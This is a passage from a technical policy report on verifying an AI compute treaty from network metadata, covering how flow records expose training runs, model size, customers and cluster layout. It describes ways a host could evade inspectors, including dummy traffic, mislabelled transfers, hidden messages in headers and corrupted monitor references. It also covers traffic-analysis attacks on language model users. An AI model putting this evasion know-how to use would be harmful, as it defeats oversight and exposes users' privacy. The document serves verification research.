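The prototype used a 40-gigabit network card. It detected both staged attacks in less than a second, reduced throughput by 7 percent and added 6 microseconds of delay. The checks used about 2 percent of the card's processing capacity and 0.5 percent of its memory. The card had no suitable timer, so the researchers simulated one by counting packets and noted that a real deployment would need a proper timer.

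These results suggest that checking traffic records need not slow a network much, but the system would not work for a treaty as it stands. Cheng and colleagues assume that the network card is trustworthy, but a host could tamper with it. The sketch also runs in the server's software, which RDMA traffic bypasses, so a training run could exchange all its gradients without the sketch recording any of them. Traffic between virtual machines on the same server never reaches the card, so the system can't verify it. The same would be true of NVLink traffic inside a server.

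An AI cluster needs to count packets on the network card itself, which BlueField-3 could in principle do, and at ten times the speed of the prototype. NVIDIA's guide does not include signed and chained flow records, and its example has only two servers, connected at 200 gigabits per second. An and colleagues tested their system on four simulated routers running on one computer. The parts of a signed flow summary are familiar, but none of these projects combines them on a 400-gigabit RDMA link whose operator might cheat.

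### Reconstructing training from flow records

The main evidence of what inspectors could learn from flow records comes from LLMPrism, a system described in 2025 for finding performance problems on platforms where many customers train language models. A platform's operator knows little about what happens inside its customers' jobs, so LLMPrism uses the platform's network flow data. It identifies the training jobs, works out how each one divides its work among machines, and then reconstructs a timeline of the training. Its developers describe the monitoring as lightweight and say that it does not interfere with the jobs.

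An inspector is in a similar position to the platform company, with traffic records but no access to the programs. The same three stages could work as follows for the model with 100 billion weights:

1. **Separate the jobs.** Machines working on the same model exchange data, and machines working on different models mostly do not. An inspector could draw a line between every two servers that exchanged a lot of data and look for connected groups. The example job would appear as a group of 400 servers. The inspector would first have to remove shared equipment such as storage servers, which would otherwise connect all the jobs.
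2. **Identify the parallelism.** Servers that hold the same layers in different copies exchange large amounts of gradients, usually toward the end of each step. Servers that hold neighboring layers of one copy exchange smaller blocks of intermediate results throughout the step. The inspector would therefore find eight rings of 50 servers each, and chains of eight servers running across the rings. This would indicate 50 copies of a model divided into eight parts.
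3. **Find the training steps.** The 49-gigabyte exchange repeats every 10 seconds, and each repetition is one step. If the host had declared the job as a 500-step adjustment to an existing model, the inspector would see it pass that limit after about 83 minutes.

Signed flow summaries would give inspectors more information than total byte counts. Byte counts might show that 400 servers were busy at the same time, but not whether they were working on one large model or fifty small ones.

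Two 2026 papers on other engineering problems support the idea that training traffic is regular enough for this. *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), which is about arranging optical connections in AI data centers, describes ordinary cloud data center traffic as predictable overall but random in its details. It describes language model training traffic as predictable in its details too, because the training program sets in advance which machines will exchange data and in what order.

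*Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) uses this regularity to speed up simulations of training networks, by skipping the periods when flows are stable. The simulation ran 120 times faster for a GPT model, with an average error of 1 percent in flow duration. The paper attributes the stable periods to exchanges at fixed intervals over the same routes. It also describes many large flows of equal size, with data-parallel flows reaching gigabytes. The speedup was only 60 times for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialized parts of the model, so this kind of training may have less regular traffic. Both results come from simulations, and real clusters also have failures, delays and other jobs competing for the network.

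A host could offer more detail by adding measurement code to its training software. *Mycroft* (2025) does this to find faults, tracing the exchanges in which many machines combine their data. This approach would be harder to justify under a metadata clause because inspectors would depend on code running inside the host's own training jobs, whereas flow records can come from the network without changing those jobs.

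Even if LLMPrism works as described, inspectors could not count on the same results if a host tried to deceive them. The platform's operator wanted accurate results, and its customers had no reason to disguise their traffic. The system was also built for platforms that mainly run training jobs. In the treaty example, most of the traffic would come from serving models, and inspectors would have to find a training job among large, irregular transfers of KV caches.

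Some disguises would take few resources. The host could send a little dummy data between unrelated jobs to make them look like one, or between parts of a serving system to imitate a ring. Inspectors could ignore transfers below a threshold, but the host could then stay just below it. The host could also vary the length of a training job's pauses, but this would leave expensive chips idle.

The gradient exchange itself would be harder to hide. In standard data parallelism, each server in the example has to send 49 gigabytes in every step, however the host divides or delays them, and a complete set of flow records would include every byte. The host could reduce the total with a low-communication method such as DiLoCo. If the servers exchanged gradients once every 500 steps, at 10 seconds per step, inspectors would see one burst every 83 minutes instead of one every 10 seconds. They could still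 identify the machines that took part, but they could no longer count the steps. DiLoCo would not remove the traffic between the layers of each copy of the model, but that traffic would be missing from the network cards' records if a copy fit inside one server or an NVLink rack.

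## What could the metadata reveal about a host's models and business?

Flow records that help inspectors find a 400-server training job would also help a rival company study it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the same conflict in AI verification generally. A host would probably worry about revealing five kinds of secrets.

| What the host wants to protect | Metadata that could expose it |
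|---|---|
| Model size and architecture | Size of each gradient exchange, number of copies, size of transfers between pipeline stages |
| Training methods | Length of a training step, number of steps, division of work among machines |
| Customer numbers and demand | Bytes leaving the site, times of day, outside addresses |
| Release timing | Start and end of long jobs, copying of weights to other sites |
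| Cluster layout | Which machines exchange data, which cables carry the most, where the storage servers are |

If the treaty caps something the metadata reveals, such as the size of training runs, inspectors need some estimate of it, so the host can't reasonably keep it entirely secret. But inspectors only need to know whether a run is above the cap, while a competitor would like the exact number of weights.

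### Calculating a model's size from its traffic

Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, explain how to predict a training run's traffic from the model's design. For *n* copies of a model with *P* weights and *s* bytes per number, the ring all-reduce formula given earlier becomes:

*D* = 2 × (*n* − 1)/*n* × *P* × *s*

Here *D* is the amount of data each copy sends per step. In their example, a small model has a 256-megabyte gradient and eight copies, so each copy sends 448 megabytes.

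A rival could do the calculation backward. Suppose a host trains eight copies of a model with 70 billion weights, using two bytes per number. The gradient is 140 gigabytes, and each copy sends 2 × 7/8 × 140 = 245 gigabytes per step. A rival who knows the size of this burst and the number of copies can solve for *P*:

*P* = 245 billion bytes / (2 × 7/8 × 2 bytes) = 70 billion

Packet headers would add about 1 percent, which the rival could subtract.

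The formula agrees with published traffic figures. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026), a paper on reducing congestion in shared training clusters, gives a total of 840 gigabytes per step for four copies of Llama 3 70B. That equals 4 × 2 × 3/4 × 140. Its figure of 2.1 terabytes for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, also fits. The match is so exact that both figures may come from the same formula, which would make them weak evidence of what an inspector would measure on a real network.

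Working out which machines make up one copy is harder. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives an example with eight pipeline stages, each divided among four GPUs, so one copy needs 32 GPUs. Suppose each copy of the 70-billion-weight model needs 64. The records would show 512 network cards that each send about 3.8 gigabytes per step. A rival who mistook each card for a separate copy would conclude that the model had only about 1 billion weights.

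Engineers at Alibaba Cloud have built a system, *SkeletonHunter*, that uses network traffic to infer how customers have set up their models (Liu, Qian et al., 2025). They wanted to find network faults in a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs, but couldn't see these setups directly. The system takes each network card's average throughput every second and groups the cards whose traffic rises and falls in the same rhythm. Cards in the same group usually hold the same part of the model in different copies, so in a 512-GPU job, groups of eight cards would indicate eight copies with 64 GPUs each. The system then uses small differences in when the bursts start to identify the pipeline stages.

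Alibaba had used SkeletonHunter in production for more than ten months, so the inferred layouts were evidently good enough for its engineers. Liu and colleagues report high accuracy in finding network faults, but that does not directly measure how often the layouts were right.

### What would make the estimate wrong

The calculation assumes ordinary data parallelism with two-byte gradients. If the host trains differently and the rival doesn't know it, the estimate can be far off. The model in this table always has 70 billion weights and eight copies.

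| Training method | Sent by each copy per step | Rival's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two-byte gradients | 245 GB | 70 billion weights |
| Four-byte gradients | 490 GB | 140 billion |
| One-byte gradients | 122.5 GB | 35 billion |
| Sharding, with weights fetched twice | 367.5 GB | 105 billion |
| Gradients compressed to a tenth | 24.5 GB | 7 billion |

Sharding means each machine stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them. Zabreyko and colleagues treat it as producing as much traffic as ordinary data parallelism. This is true if the machines keep the fetched weights until the end of the step, but they often discard them halfway through to save memory and fetch them again later. In that case, they exchange the weights twice and the gradients once, which raises the traffic by half.

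These complications give the host limited protection. Developers use only a few number formats and kinds of sharding, so the rival would have a short list of possible sizes and could use other information to choose among them. Compression is harder to guess because its strength can vary.

A mixture-of-experts model with 70 billion weights might use only 10 billion of them for each token. Its gradients could be as large as those of an ordinary model with 70 billion weights, but it would take much less compute to run, and the rival could not tell this from the gradient traffic alone. The experts may also have fewer copies than the rest of the model, so the rival could not apply one value of *n* to all the traffic.

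The estimate also depends on how the machines combine their gradients. Avesani and colleagues compare the ring with a tree, in which machines pass their results up to a central machine, which sends the sum back down. The total traffic is the same, but machines in the middle of the tree send more than those at the ends. A rival would therefore have to add up the traffic of the whole group rather than measure one machine.

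### What a daily total would hide

The calculation requires the size of a single burst. If the host reports only a daily total, the rival can't tell the 70-billion-weight model from one twice as large that takes twice as long per step.

| | 70 billion weights | 140 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a step | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Sent by each copy per step | 245 GB | 490 GB |
| Steps per day | 8,640 | 4,320 |
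| Sent by each copy per day | 2,116,800 GB | 2,116,800 GB |

A five-minute total would also be 7,350 gigabytes for both models. Inspectors could still see that the machines were exchanging far more data than they would need to answer text requests.

A series of exact totals would be riskier for the host than a single one, because training steps rarely fit evenly into a reporting period. If the smaller model takes 11 seconds per step, most five-minute periods would contain 27 or 28 bursts, for totals of 6,615 or 6,860 gigabytes. The difference of 245 gigabytes is the size of one burst, from which the rival could again calculate the number of weights. Interruptions and other jobs would make the pattern less clear, but a host that wanted to hide the model's size would need to round the totals as well as lengthen the periods.

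### Architecture and training methods

Transfers between pipeline stages could expose a model's width, or how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Avesani and colleagues calculate the size of such a transfer by multiplying the number of tokens in the batch by the width and the bytes per number. Suppose a rival sees repeated transfers of 67 megabytes. At two bytes per number, this could mean 4,096 tokens and a width of 8,192, or 8,192 tokens and a width of 4,096.

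The rival could use the model's total size to decide between the two widths. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula in which the number of weights in each layer of a typical model is about 13 times the square of the width. For a model with 70 billion weights, a width of 8,192 would give about 80 layers, while a width of 4,096 would give about 320, which is implausibly many. The rival would then have a good idea of the model's size, width and depth without seeing any of its contents.

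More detailed records could expose more. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of hardware security, describes an attack on the connections between a GPU, its memory and the rest of the server. The attackers used only memory addresses and the amounts of data read and written, so encrypting the data would not have stopped them. A treaty tap on the network would not record most of these reads and writes. But an RDMA header contains a memory address, which is a reason to leave that field out of the clause.

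Traffic could also help a rival estimate how much data the host trains on. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If each of the 512 GPUs performs 400 trillion operations per second, together they can process about 4.9 million tokens in a 10-second step and about 1.3 trillion in a 30-day run. The declared chip type gives an upper limit on the speed, but the rival would have to guess how efficiently the host uses its chips.

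How a company divides work among machines is also valuable information, since an efficient arrangement can save a lot of chip time. Avesani and colleagues point out that technical reports on leading models often omit this information or report it inconsistently. An observer would also be able to collect it quickly, as *LLMPrism* (2025) needed only about a minute of flow data to group GPUs into jobs.

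### Customers, demand and release dates

The amount of data leaving a site can show how busy its models are. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that formatting adds about 200 bytes to each token sent on its own, so the number of bytes depends mainly on the number of tokens and hardly at all on the content of the answers. At the earlier figure of 250 bytes in total per token, a site that sends 10 terabytes a day produces about 40 billion tokens. If customers pay $5 per million tokens, its revenue is $200,000 a day.

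Providers sometimes put several tokens in one message, which would make this estimate too low. But a rival could buy an ordinary account, measure the bytes per token in the answers it receives, and correct the estimate. With five-minute figures, the rival could also see how demand responded to a price cut or a competitor's new model. Outside addresses could reveal which countries customers are in, or even which companies they are.

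Packet-level records of this traffic could also expose what customers are doing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses only the size, direction and timing of packets in encrypted traffic collected from 60,000 exchanges with ten language models.

| What they tried to identify | Choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered | 10 | 97.7% |
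| The type of prompt, such as programming or summarizing | 6 | 76.7% |
| The task of a team of AI agents | 10 | Up to 90.7% |

Rewording the prompts made the models harder to identify but did not eliminate the leak. The observer could still detect tasks from the traffic of only one agent in the team.

Pouryousef and colleagues gave the observer several advantages that an inspector might not have. The observer knew all the possible answers in advance, had labeled examples of each, and could tell where every exchange started and ended. The ten models were small, and the researchers ran the experiments on a server with two GPUs. An inspector at the boundary of a commercial data center would see many users' traffic mixed together.

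Other attacks target the conversation itself. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses packet sizes and timing to detect whether a user is discussing a particular sensitive topic, and describes the weakness as industry-wide. *NetEcho* (2025) attempts to recover the text of conversations, partly by estimating the length of each token from the length of its packet. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) studies similar risks for AI agents. All these methods depend on individual packets, so five-minute totals would prevent them, but cleartext headers recorded at the site's boundary would still allow them.

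Less detailed records can reveal little about models. *OmniPilot* (2026), which recommends hardware for running language models, reports a failed attempt to learn from the records of 500,000 jobs on a shared cluster. The records came from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, and did not include the model, the number format or the rate of token production. Only 903 jobs appeared to use vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The records did show which hardware users wanted. A single H100 GPU accounted for 43 percent of the demand and a single A100 for 38 percent. For a cloud company, that would be useful information about its customers.

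A host may also want to conceal when it will release a model. In Liu and colleagues' data, about half of the containers (the packaged programs that run on each machine) lasted less than an hour. Customers typically tested their programs on cheaper hardware before training on better machines, where containers lasted longer. A rival that saw a change from many short jobs to one long job could therefore infer when training had started.

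Metadata may also reveal when training ends. Avesani and colleagues note that checkpoints travel over the network that connects the cluster with storage and outside services. If the gradient exchanges stop and the host soon copies a 140-gigabyte file to dozens of sites that serve customers, a release is probably near. A rival could move up its own launch, and officials with access to the records could trade on the information.

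### Cluster layout useful to an attacker

Training is sensitive to small network problems, so flow records could help a saboteur. Liu and colleagues report that an extra 10 microseconds of round-trip delay can slow training by about 20 percent, and that losing a connection for more than four seconds can stop the whole job. Zabreyko and colleagues explain that a ring all-reduce produces only one flow into each rack and one out, however many of the rack's machines belong to the ring. A saboteur with the flow records would know which of these connections to attack.

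A thief could use the metadata to look for the model weights. The servers that store them would stand out because they send the same large file to many machines. The records would also show which machines administrators connect from. This information would not be enough to break in, but it would save an intruder time once inside.

A site's layout is more sensitive if the site also does military or other secret work. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers separately from other data centers and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can monitor them closely with less loss of privacy. This would be easier for new sites than for existing ones.

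### How much could a rival learn without a treaty?

Some of these secrets are already partly exposed, because anyone can buy access to a commercial model and experiment with it. Ellis and colleagues tested how much an ordinary customer could learn through an API, the interface that lets customers' programs send prompts to a model. They assumed that the customer receives only the answer, the probability of each chosen token, and the time the response takes. Their method has two parts:

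1. **Estimate the width.** The customer sends thousands of strange prompts, each many times, and records the probabilities of the tokens that come back. The width limits how many independent patterns these probabilities can contain, so the customer can estimate it by counting the patterns.
2. **Estimate the depth and size.** The customer sends prompts of different lengths and measures the delay. For long prompts, this is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the width times the square of the prompt's length. Timings from models with known designs supply the missing constant, and the formula with 13 times the square of the width then gives the approximate number of weights.

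On 32 open models, the width estimates were off by an average of 23 percent. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by an average of about 53 percent, even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the correct width. With the estimated width, the average error in total size was about 65 percent. At that error, a model with 70 billion weights could appear to have anywhere from about 25 billion to 115 billion. The largest model tested had 30 billion weights, so the method might do better or worse on leading commercial models.

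The attack is also expensive. It typically used about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. A state could easily afford that, though the provider might notice a customer sending so many strange prompts. An earlier attack found a model's width much more cheaply, but providers have since removed or restricted the API features it relied on, which suggests that they consider such details worth protecting.

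Rivals can send prompts to a released model but not to one still in training, so a metadata clause would add less to what they can learn about the released model. Detailed traffic records could still give them a much better estimate of its size than the rough one they have now. The records could also expose how many chips the company used, how it divided the work and how many other customers it has, none of which an API shows. A host would have the strongest grounds for objecting to records that reveal these facts or details of an unreleased model.

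### Ways to reveal less, and what inspectors would lose

The simplest remedy is a longer reporting period. Five-minute totals would hide the rhythm that SkeletonHunter uses and all the packet details that the attacks on users rely on. But they would also hide the short-term variation that inspectors, or Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, could use to recognize training. The parties could let an on-site device analyze the detailed readings and report only its conclusion, but the host could then dispute that conclusion and ask to see how the device reached it.

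If the host rounded each copy's five-minute total to the nearest 2,000 gigabytes, the rival could no longer find the size of a burst by subtraction, because 6,615 and 6,860 would both become 6,000. Inspectors could still recognize a large exchange.

But rounding each network card's total separately would create a loophole. Suppose 64 cards serve one copy of the model, and the host rounds each card's total to the nearest 100 gigabytes. Each card could send just under 50 gigabytes in five minutes, and the host would report zero. Together the cards could send almost 3,200 gigabytes, enough for 13 training steps, so the host could train the model at about 23 seconds per step without reporting any traffic. The clause should require the host to add the totals before rounding, or to round every card's total up.

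Delaying the metadata would help conceal release dates and changes in demand. Inspectors could receive figures for internal traffic within minutes, and figures for traffic leaving the site, which reveal the most about customers, after a month. They would then quickly see training inside one site, but if the host split a run between two sites, they might not see the traffic between those sites until a month later.

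Coded addresses could protect customers and make the cluster harder to map. The host would replace each address with a random code, but inspectors could still see that machine 7F3 sent 49 gigabytes to machine A21. If the codes never changed, traffic patterns would still show the cluster's shape, but a saboteur would not know where the machines were. If the codes changed every day, inspectors could not tell whether the same machines had been training together for a month. Inspectors would also need a way to have the host reveal a suspicious machine's location so they could visit it. For customers, the host could report a country or region instead of an address, though inspectors might then miss a second AI site among the recipients.

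Random noise can hide a brief event, but it can't hide a job's average traffic for long, because the errors average out. Suppose the host adds a random error, typically 500 gigabytes, to each five-minute figure. A day has 288 such figures, so the error in their average would be only about 500/√288, or 29 gigabytes. Noise would also make it harder to check the sender's count against the receiver's, because the host could blame any mismatch on the noise.

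The parties would also have to agree on who chooses the noise. Cankaya and colleagues describe a "coin-flip protocol" for a related problem, in which a gateway device replaces certain header fields with random values so that the host can't hide messages in them. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result. The protocol would not work for noise, because inspectors would know the result and could subtract it.

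The host could instead send dummy data to keep the traffic constant. Cankaya and colleagues propose fixing the number of packets per connection in each short period, to stop the host from sending secret messages through packet timing. The same method could hide demand. In Cankaya's earlier estimate, a unit of 256 GPUs needs only about 0.77 gigabits per second to send its answers, so the host could constantly send 1 gigabit per second without needing much more bandwidth. Inspectors would still know the maximum amount of data that could leave, but not how much of the data sent was real. At that rate, the host could send the 245 gigabytes for one copy of the 70-billion-weight model to another site in about 33 minutes. This is too slow for ordinary training but might be fast enough for a low-communication method.

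Dummy data would be a poor remedy inside the cluster. To hide the pauses between gradient exchanges, the host would have to fill some of its fastest links continuously, which could slow the real work. It would also have to fill them when the machines were only serving models, so inspectors could no longer use traffic volume to tell serving from training.

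## How would inspectors know that the metadata are true and complete?

Rounding, delays and coded addresses would leave inspectors with less data, so they would need more confidence in what remained. That data could be incomplete or false in three ways. A link between machines might have no monitor. A monitor might record the wrong number of bytes. Or the number might be right but its label false, for example if the host called a gradient exchange a KV cache transfer. Signatures help little with any of these problems, because they only protect a record after a device has written it.

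### Links without a monitor

Optical fiber is easier to monitor than copper wire. A splitter made of fused strands of glass diverts 5 or 10 percent of the light to a recorder, while the rest continues to its destination. Copper wire has no equivalent splitter. Cankaya explains that a tap on a copper link has to receive the electrical signal, convert it to digital data and transmit it again. At the highest speeds, as little as one part in 32,000 of the signal's power may remain after it travels through the link, so the tap would need elaborate processing to read it.

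NVIDIA's NVL72 racks connect 72 GPUs with copper, which is cheap over a few meters. Cankaya sees two possible ways to copy some of the traffic. The maker of the switches inside the rack could add an output for the copy, or the makers of retimers, chips that clean up a signal partway along a wire, could add one to theirs. Each retimer would delay the traffic by about 60 nanoseconds, and probably more at the highest speeds. Both options need the manufacturer's help, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before production could start.

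Some fiber links have too little light to spare for a splitter. In Google's TPU pods, light of the same wavelength travels both ways through one fiber. A tap would need extra parts to separate the two directions, which would weaken the signal, and the pod's optical switches already use up much of the signal loss that the link can tolerate. The short, cheap fiber links inside many NVIDIA clusters have a similar problem. Cankaya estimates that replacing them would cost about 1 percent of the price of an existing data center, or 0.1 percent if the owner chose suitable parts from the start.

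These blind spots matter because a whole frontier training run might fit inside a TPU pod or a planned NVL576 rack. Cankaya proposes relying more on the storage network and the site's outside links. A hidden job still has to receive instructions, load data and send its results somewhere, so it should leave traces on those links.

That argument works much better for inspectors who can check the contents of the traffic. A training set of 1.3 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, is about 5 terabytes. The storage network of Cankaya's 256-GPU unit carries that much in less than half a minute at its estimated average use. Inspectors who saw only byte counts would probably not notice the data set among ordinary traffic, so the blind spots would remain a serious gap under a metadata clause.

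Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a memory test that could make hidden training harder. Inspectors would fill a machine's memory with random data, then request random pieces of it and time the replies to confirm that no room was left for anything else. A hidden training run would lose its progress unless the host had saved it elsewhere, and saving it would create traffic on the storage network. Clearing a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and clearing its drives hours. To Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that timing replies over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's, so a host might be able to answer from a neighboring machine.

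Inspectors would also have to rule out links that the host never declared. If they monitored several points along a route, traffic that appeared at one point but not the next might have taken another path. This would not reveal a link that avoided every monitor. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, therefore recommends a guarded perimeter around the monitored machines. The perimeter would combine metal enclosures, filters on power cables, radio noise to drown out hidden signals, sensors to detect them, and unannounced inspections.

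The survey's design allows a leak of a few kilobits per second, because stopping every bit would cost far more. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years. The survey estimates that parts would cost less than 1 percent of the cluster's price, but this estimate comes from three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the whole design.

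The parties would have to decide how much equipment each perimeter should enclose. A perimeter around every rack would let few machines communicate unobserved, but it would cost more than one around each pod or around the whole site. For serving, MIRI considers a pod the largest unit that inspectors need to enclose, or two pods if one processes prompts and the other generates answers. Training can involve many pods exchanging gradients, so inspectors would have to monitor the links between them or draw a much larger perimeter.

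### Checking the host's numbers against each other

On a monitored link, inspectors can test a record by comparing it with others. Every byte that one machine sends must either arrive at another or get lost on the way:

bytes sent = bytes received + bytes lost

Suppose four network cards, A to D, connect to one switch and to nothing else. In one five-minute period, A sends 50 gigabytes to B, B sends 30 to C, C sends 40 to D, and D sends 20 to A. The switch drops 1 gigabyte of the traffic from A to B. The cards and the switch each report what they counted, in gigabytes:

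| Card | Sent, by the card's count | Arrived at the switch from the card | Left the switch for the card | Received, by the card's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 49 | 49 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **140** | **140** | **139** | **139** |

The totals agree, since 140 = 139 + 1. If the host leaves out C's record of sending 40 gigabytes to D, the cards' reports of data sent add up to only 100 gigabytes, while data received and lost still come to 140. Inspectors can see that 40 gigabytes are missing, and they can trace the gap to C because its row shows that the switch counted 40 gigabytes from the card while the card reported sending nothing.

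To hide the omission, the host would have to change three more numbers: the switch's count of traffic from C, its count of traffic to D, and D's count of what it received. A host that controls all five devices could do this, so the check can only prove that the records are consistent. Inspectors need at least one count that the host can't alter. They could put splitters on all the cables and connect their own counter to a few, chosen at random so that the host would not know in advance which records would be checked. They would then compare the counter's totals with the host's reports.

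Real totals would rarely match exactly. A 400-gigabit link carries 50 megabytes per millisecond, so two devices that end their five-minute periods a millisecond apart could disagree by that much. But a byte that one device counts too late for one period will appear in the next, so these errors don't build up. Inspectors should therefore compare running totals over days, where a small, steady omission would keep growing. They would also need to know about any switches that add gradients together in transit, because less data leaves such a switch than enters it.

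Cankaya proposes a related check on computing power called resource accounting. A simulation would estimate how much of the hardware's memory and processing capacity the declared work should have occupied, and inspectors would compare this with the tokens or gradients the machines produced. If chips were busy all day and the declared jobs accounted for only 60 percent of their work, inspectors would ask about the rest. The method could cover racks whose internal traffic nobody can monitor, but Cankaya gives no results for it.

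### Testing whether a label is true

Correct byte counts don't show what the bytes were for. In the earlier example, one 50-megabyte transfer between two servers carried gradients, and another between the same servers carried a KV cache. A host could label both as KV caches, and every total would still agree.

Inspectors could test the labels by having a secure computer repeat the work behind a few randomly chosen transfers. For a transfer that the host had labeled as the KV cache for layer 41 of a certain model, the test would go as follows:

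1. The inspectors' tap saves the transfer before the host knows that it will be part of the sample.
2. The host gives an isolated group of computers on its own site the declared model, the prompt and the key to the encrypted transfer.
3. These computers run the model on the prompt and calculate the cache for layer 41.
4. They compare the result with the saved transfer and report only whether the two match.

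At two bytes per number, the transfer contains 25 million numbers. Gradients from a training run would not match the cache that the declared model produces from the declared prompt, so inspectors would almost certainly detect a false label.

The host might worry that the inspectors' computers would leak its secrets, and the inspectors might worry that the host's computers would give false results. In Cankaya's design, each side runs the test on its own equipment, possibly alongside a third party's, and no result leaves the site unless all the results match. Each side would probably need ordinary AI chips to repeat the work quickly, and it might not trust those either. A small, simple device would therefore give the chips the inputs but not the saved transfer, then compare their output with it. This would prevent a compromised chip from copying the expected answer.

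The number of tests does not depend on the size of the site. If a fraction *p* of the transfers have false labels and inspectors test *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cankaya's paper gives these values:

| Transfers tested | If 1% of labels are false | If 0.1% of labels are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
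| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

A forbidden training run that produced a tenth of all transfers would be much easier to find, because 44 tests would have a 99 percent chance of detecting it. The formula holds only if the sample is random and no test misses a false label.

An honest host might also fail the test. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. On AI chips, the order depends partly on the batch size, which is the number of requests being processed together. Cankaya argues that the test can reproduce the result exactly if the host records the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes while a model is serving users, and the host can record it as a single number. If exact repetition proves too hard, saving the sampled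 transfer itself would let the parties accept tiny differences.

A metadata clause is weakest on verification because it lets the host keep the contents encrypted. The parties could agree that the host will decrypt a few hundred random transfers a month, which would expose far less than general access. But a host whose keys exist only inside protected hardware could not decrypt even those.

### Hidden messages in headers

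A sender can choose the values of some header fields fairly freely, so two machines that had agreed on a code could use those values to exchange messages. They could also encode messages in the timing and order of packets. Inspectors would see an ordinary connection with a correct byte count and miss the instructions or results it also carried.

The simplest defense is to leave the sender fewer choices. A clause could fix the value of every field that the network doesn't need to vary, require counters to start at zero, and set the order in which machines send their reports. Software engineers already do something similar for digital signatures. The standards Cankaya cites for the XML and JSON data formats require two documents with the same meaning to end up as the same bytes. Values such as a chip's temperature can't be fixed, but the host can report them less often or in less detail.

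Hosts could also hide messages in the metadata that the clause adds. For example, a host that could choose any job ID could encode a message in it, so the clause should require the host to number its jobs in order.

A device on the link, called an "active warden", can enforce these rules. It rewrites each header into the agreed form, replaces values that serve no purpose, and can even out the timing of packets. Researchers at Rice University built one, NetWarden, from a programmable switch and claimed it was the first practical device of its kind to work at high speed. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version with its rules built permanently into the circuits, which nobody has made.

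Wardens suit north-south traffic best. A model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token, so users would not notice a small extra delay. The same delay between machines in a training job could slow the whole job. A warden's changes could also invalidate the authentication tags described earlier, so the host would have to exclude the changed fields from the tag or add the tag after the traffic passes the warden.

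None of this would remove every hidden message, but that may not be necessary. Cankaya considers a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces about 100 million tokens per second. Secretly sending out 0.1 percent of those tokens would take at least 1.6 megabits per second. Cankaya estimates that around 100 bits per second could still get through after strict formatting, but describes all these figures as informed guesses, made without data on the traffic that real AI sites exchange with the outside world.

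### An independent check on the electrical supply

The comparisons so far mostly use data from the host's own devices. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a host could replay old chip readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. The inspectors' own current probe avoids this problem because the current a chip draws depends on what it is actually doing.

Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings with such a probe. The detector was trained only on declared work, which here meant reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. It scored how unusual each five-second window was. The alarm threshold was set so that 5 percent of the windows in a second set of recordings of declared work exceeded it. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were over the threshold.

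The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows under each of five kinds of disguise. It caught 188 hidden episodes, the shortest only about five seconds long. That result is slightly weaker than it sounds because 47 of the episodes began while an alarm was already on.

The single false alarm in 8.8 hours is harder to interpret because the chip was idle for almost all of that time. It served a model for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred during that period, but it was too short to statistically rule out a rate as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 GPUs.

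The method also depends on the reference, meaning the two sets of recordings of declared work. Kimpson changed the reference in several ways to see how the monitor would fail:

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Caught all 188 episodes | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only answer-writing in both sets | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | Alarm on for 99.97% of idle time |
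| Idle time missing from the first set but present in the second | Missed all 188 episodes | No false alarms |
| Some training in the second set | Missed one test run completely | Fewer windows flagged |

Inspectors would notice the failure in the second row because the alarm would sound almost constantly. The last two are more dangerous because the monitor stops raising alarms. In the last case, the added training made up just over 5 percent of the second set, so a threshold set to leave 5 percent of windows above it fell among the training scores.

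Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely enough to be sure that no training took place. They should also spread the recording over several days, since a reference from a single session led the monitor to wrongly flag 29 percent of answer-writing on other days. Afterward, they could test the monitor by running some training themselves. This would have exposed the failure in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of openly run training, but not the one in the last row, where it caught more than 99 percent of open training and missed only the disguised run. So the test should include training that closely resembles the declared work.

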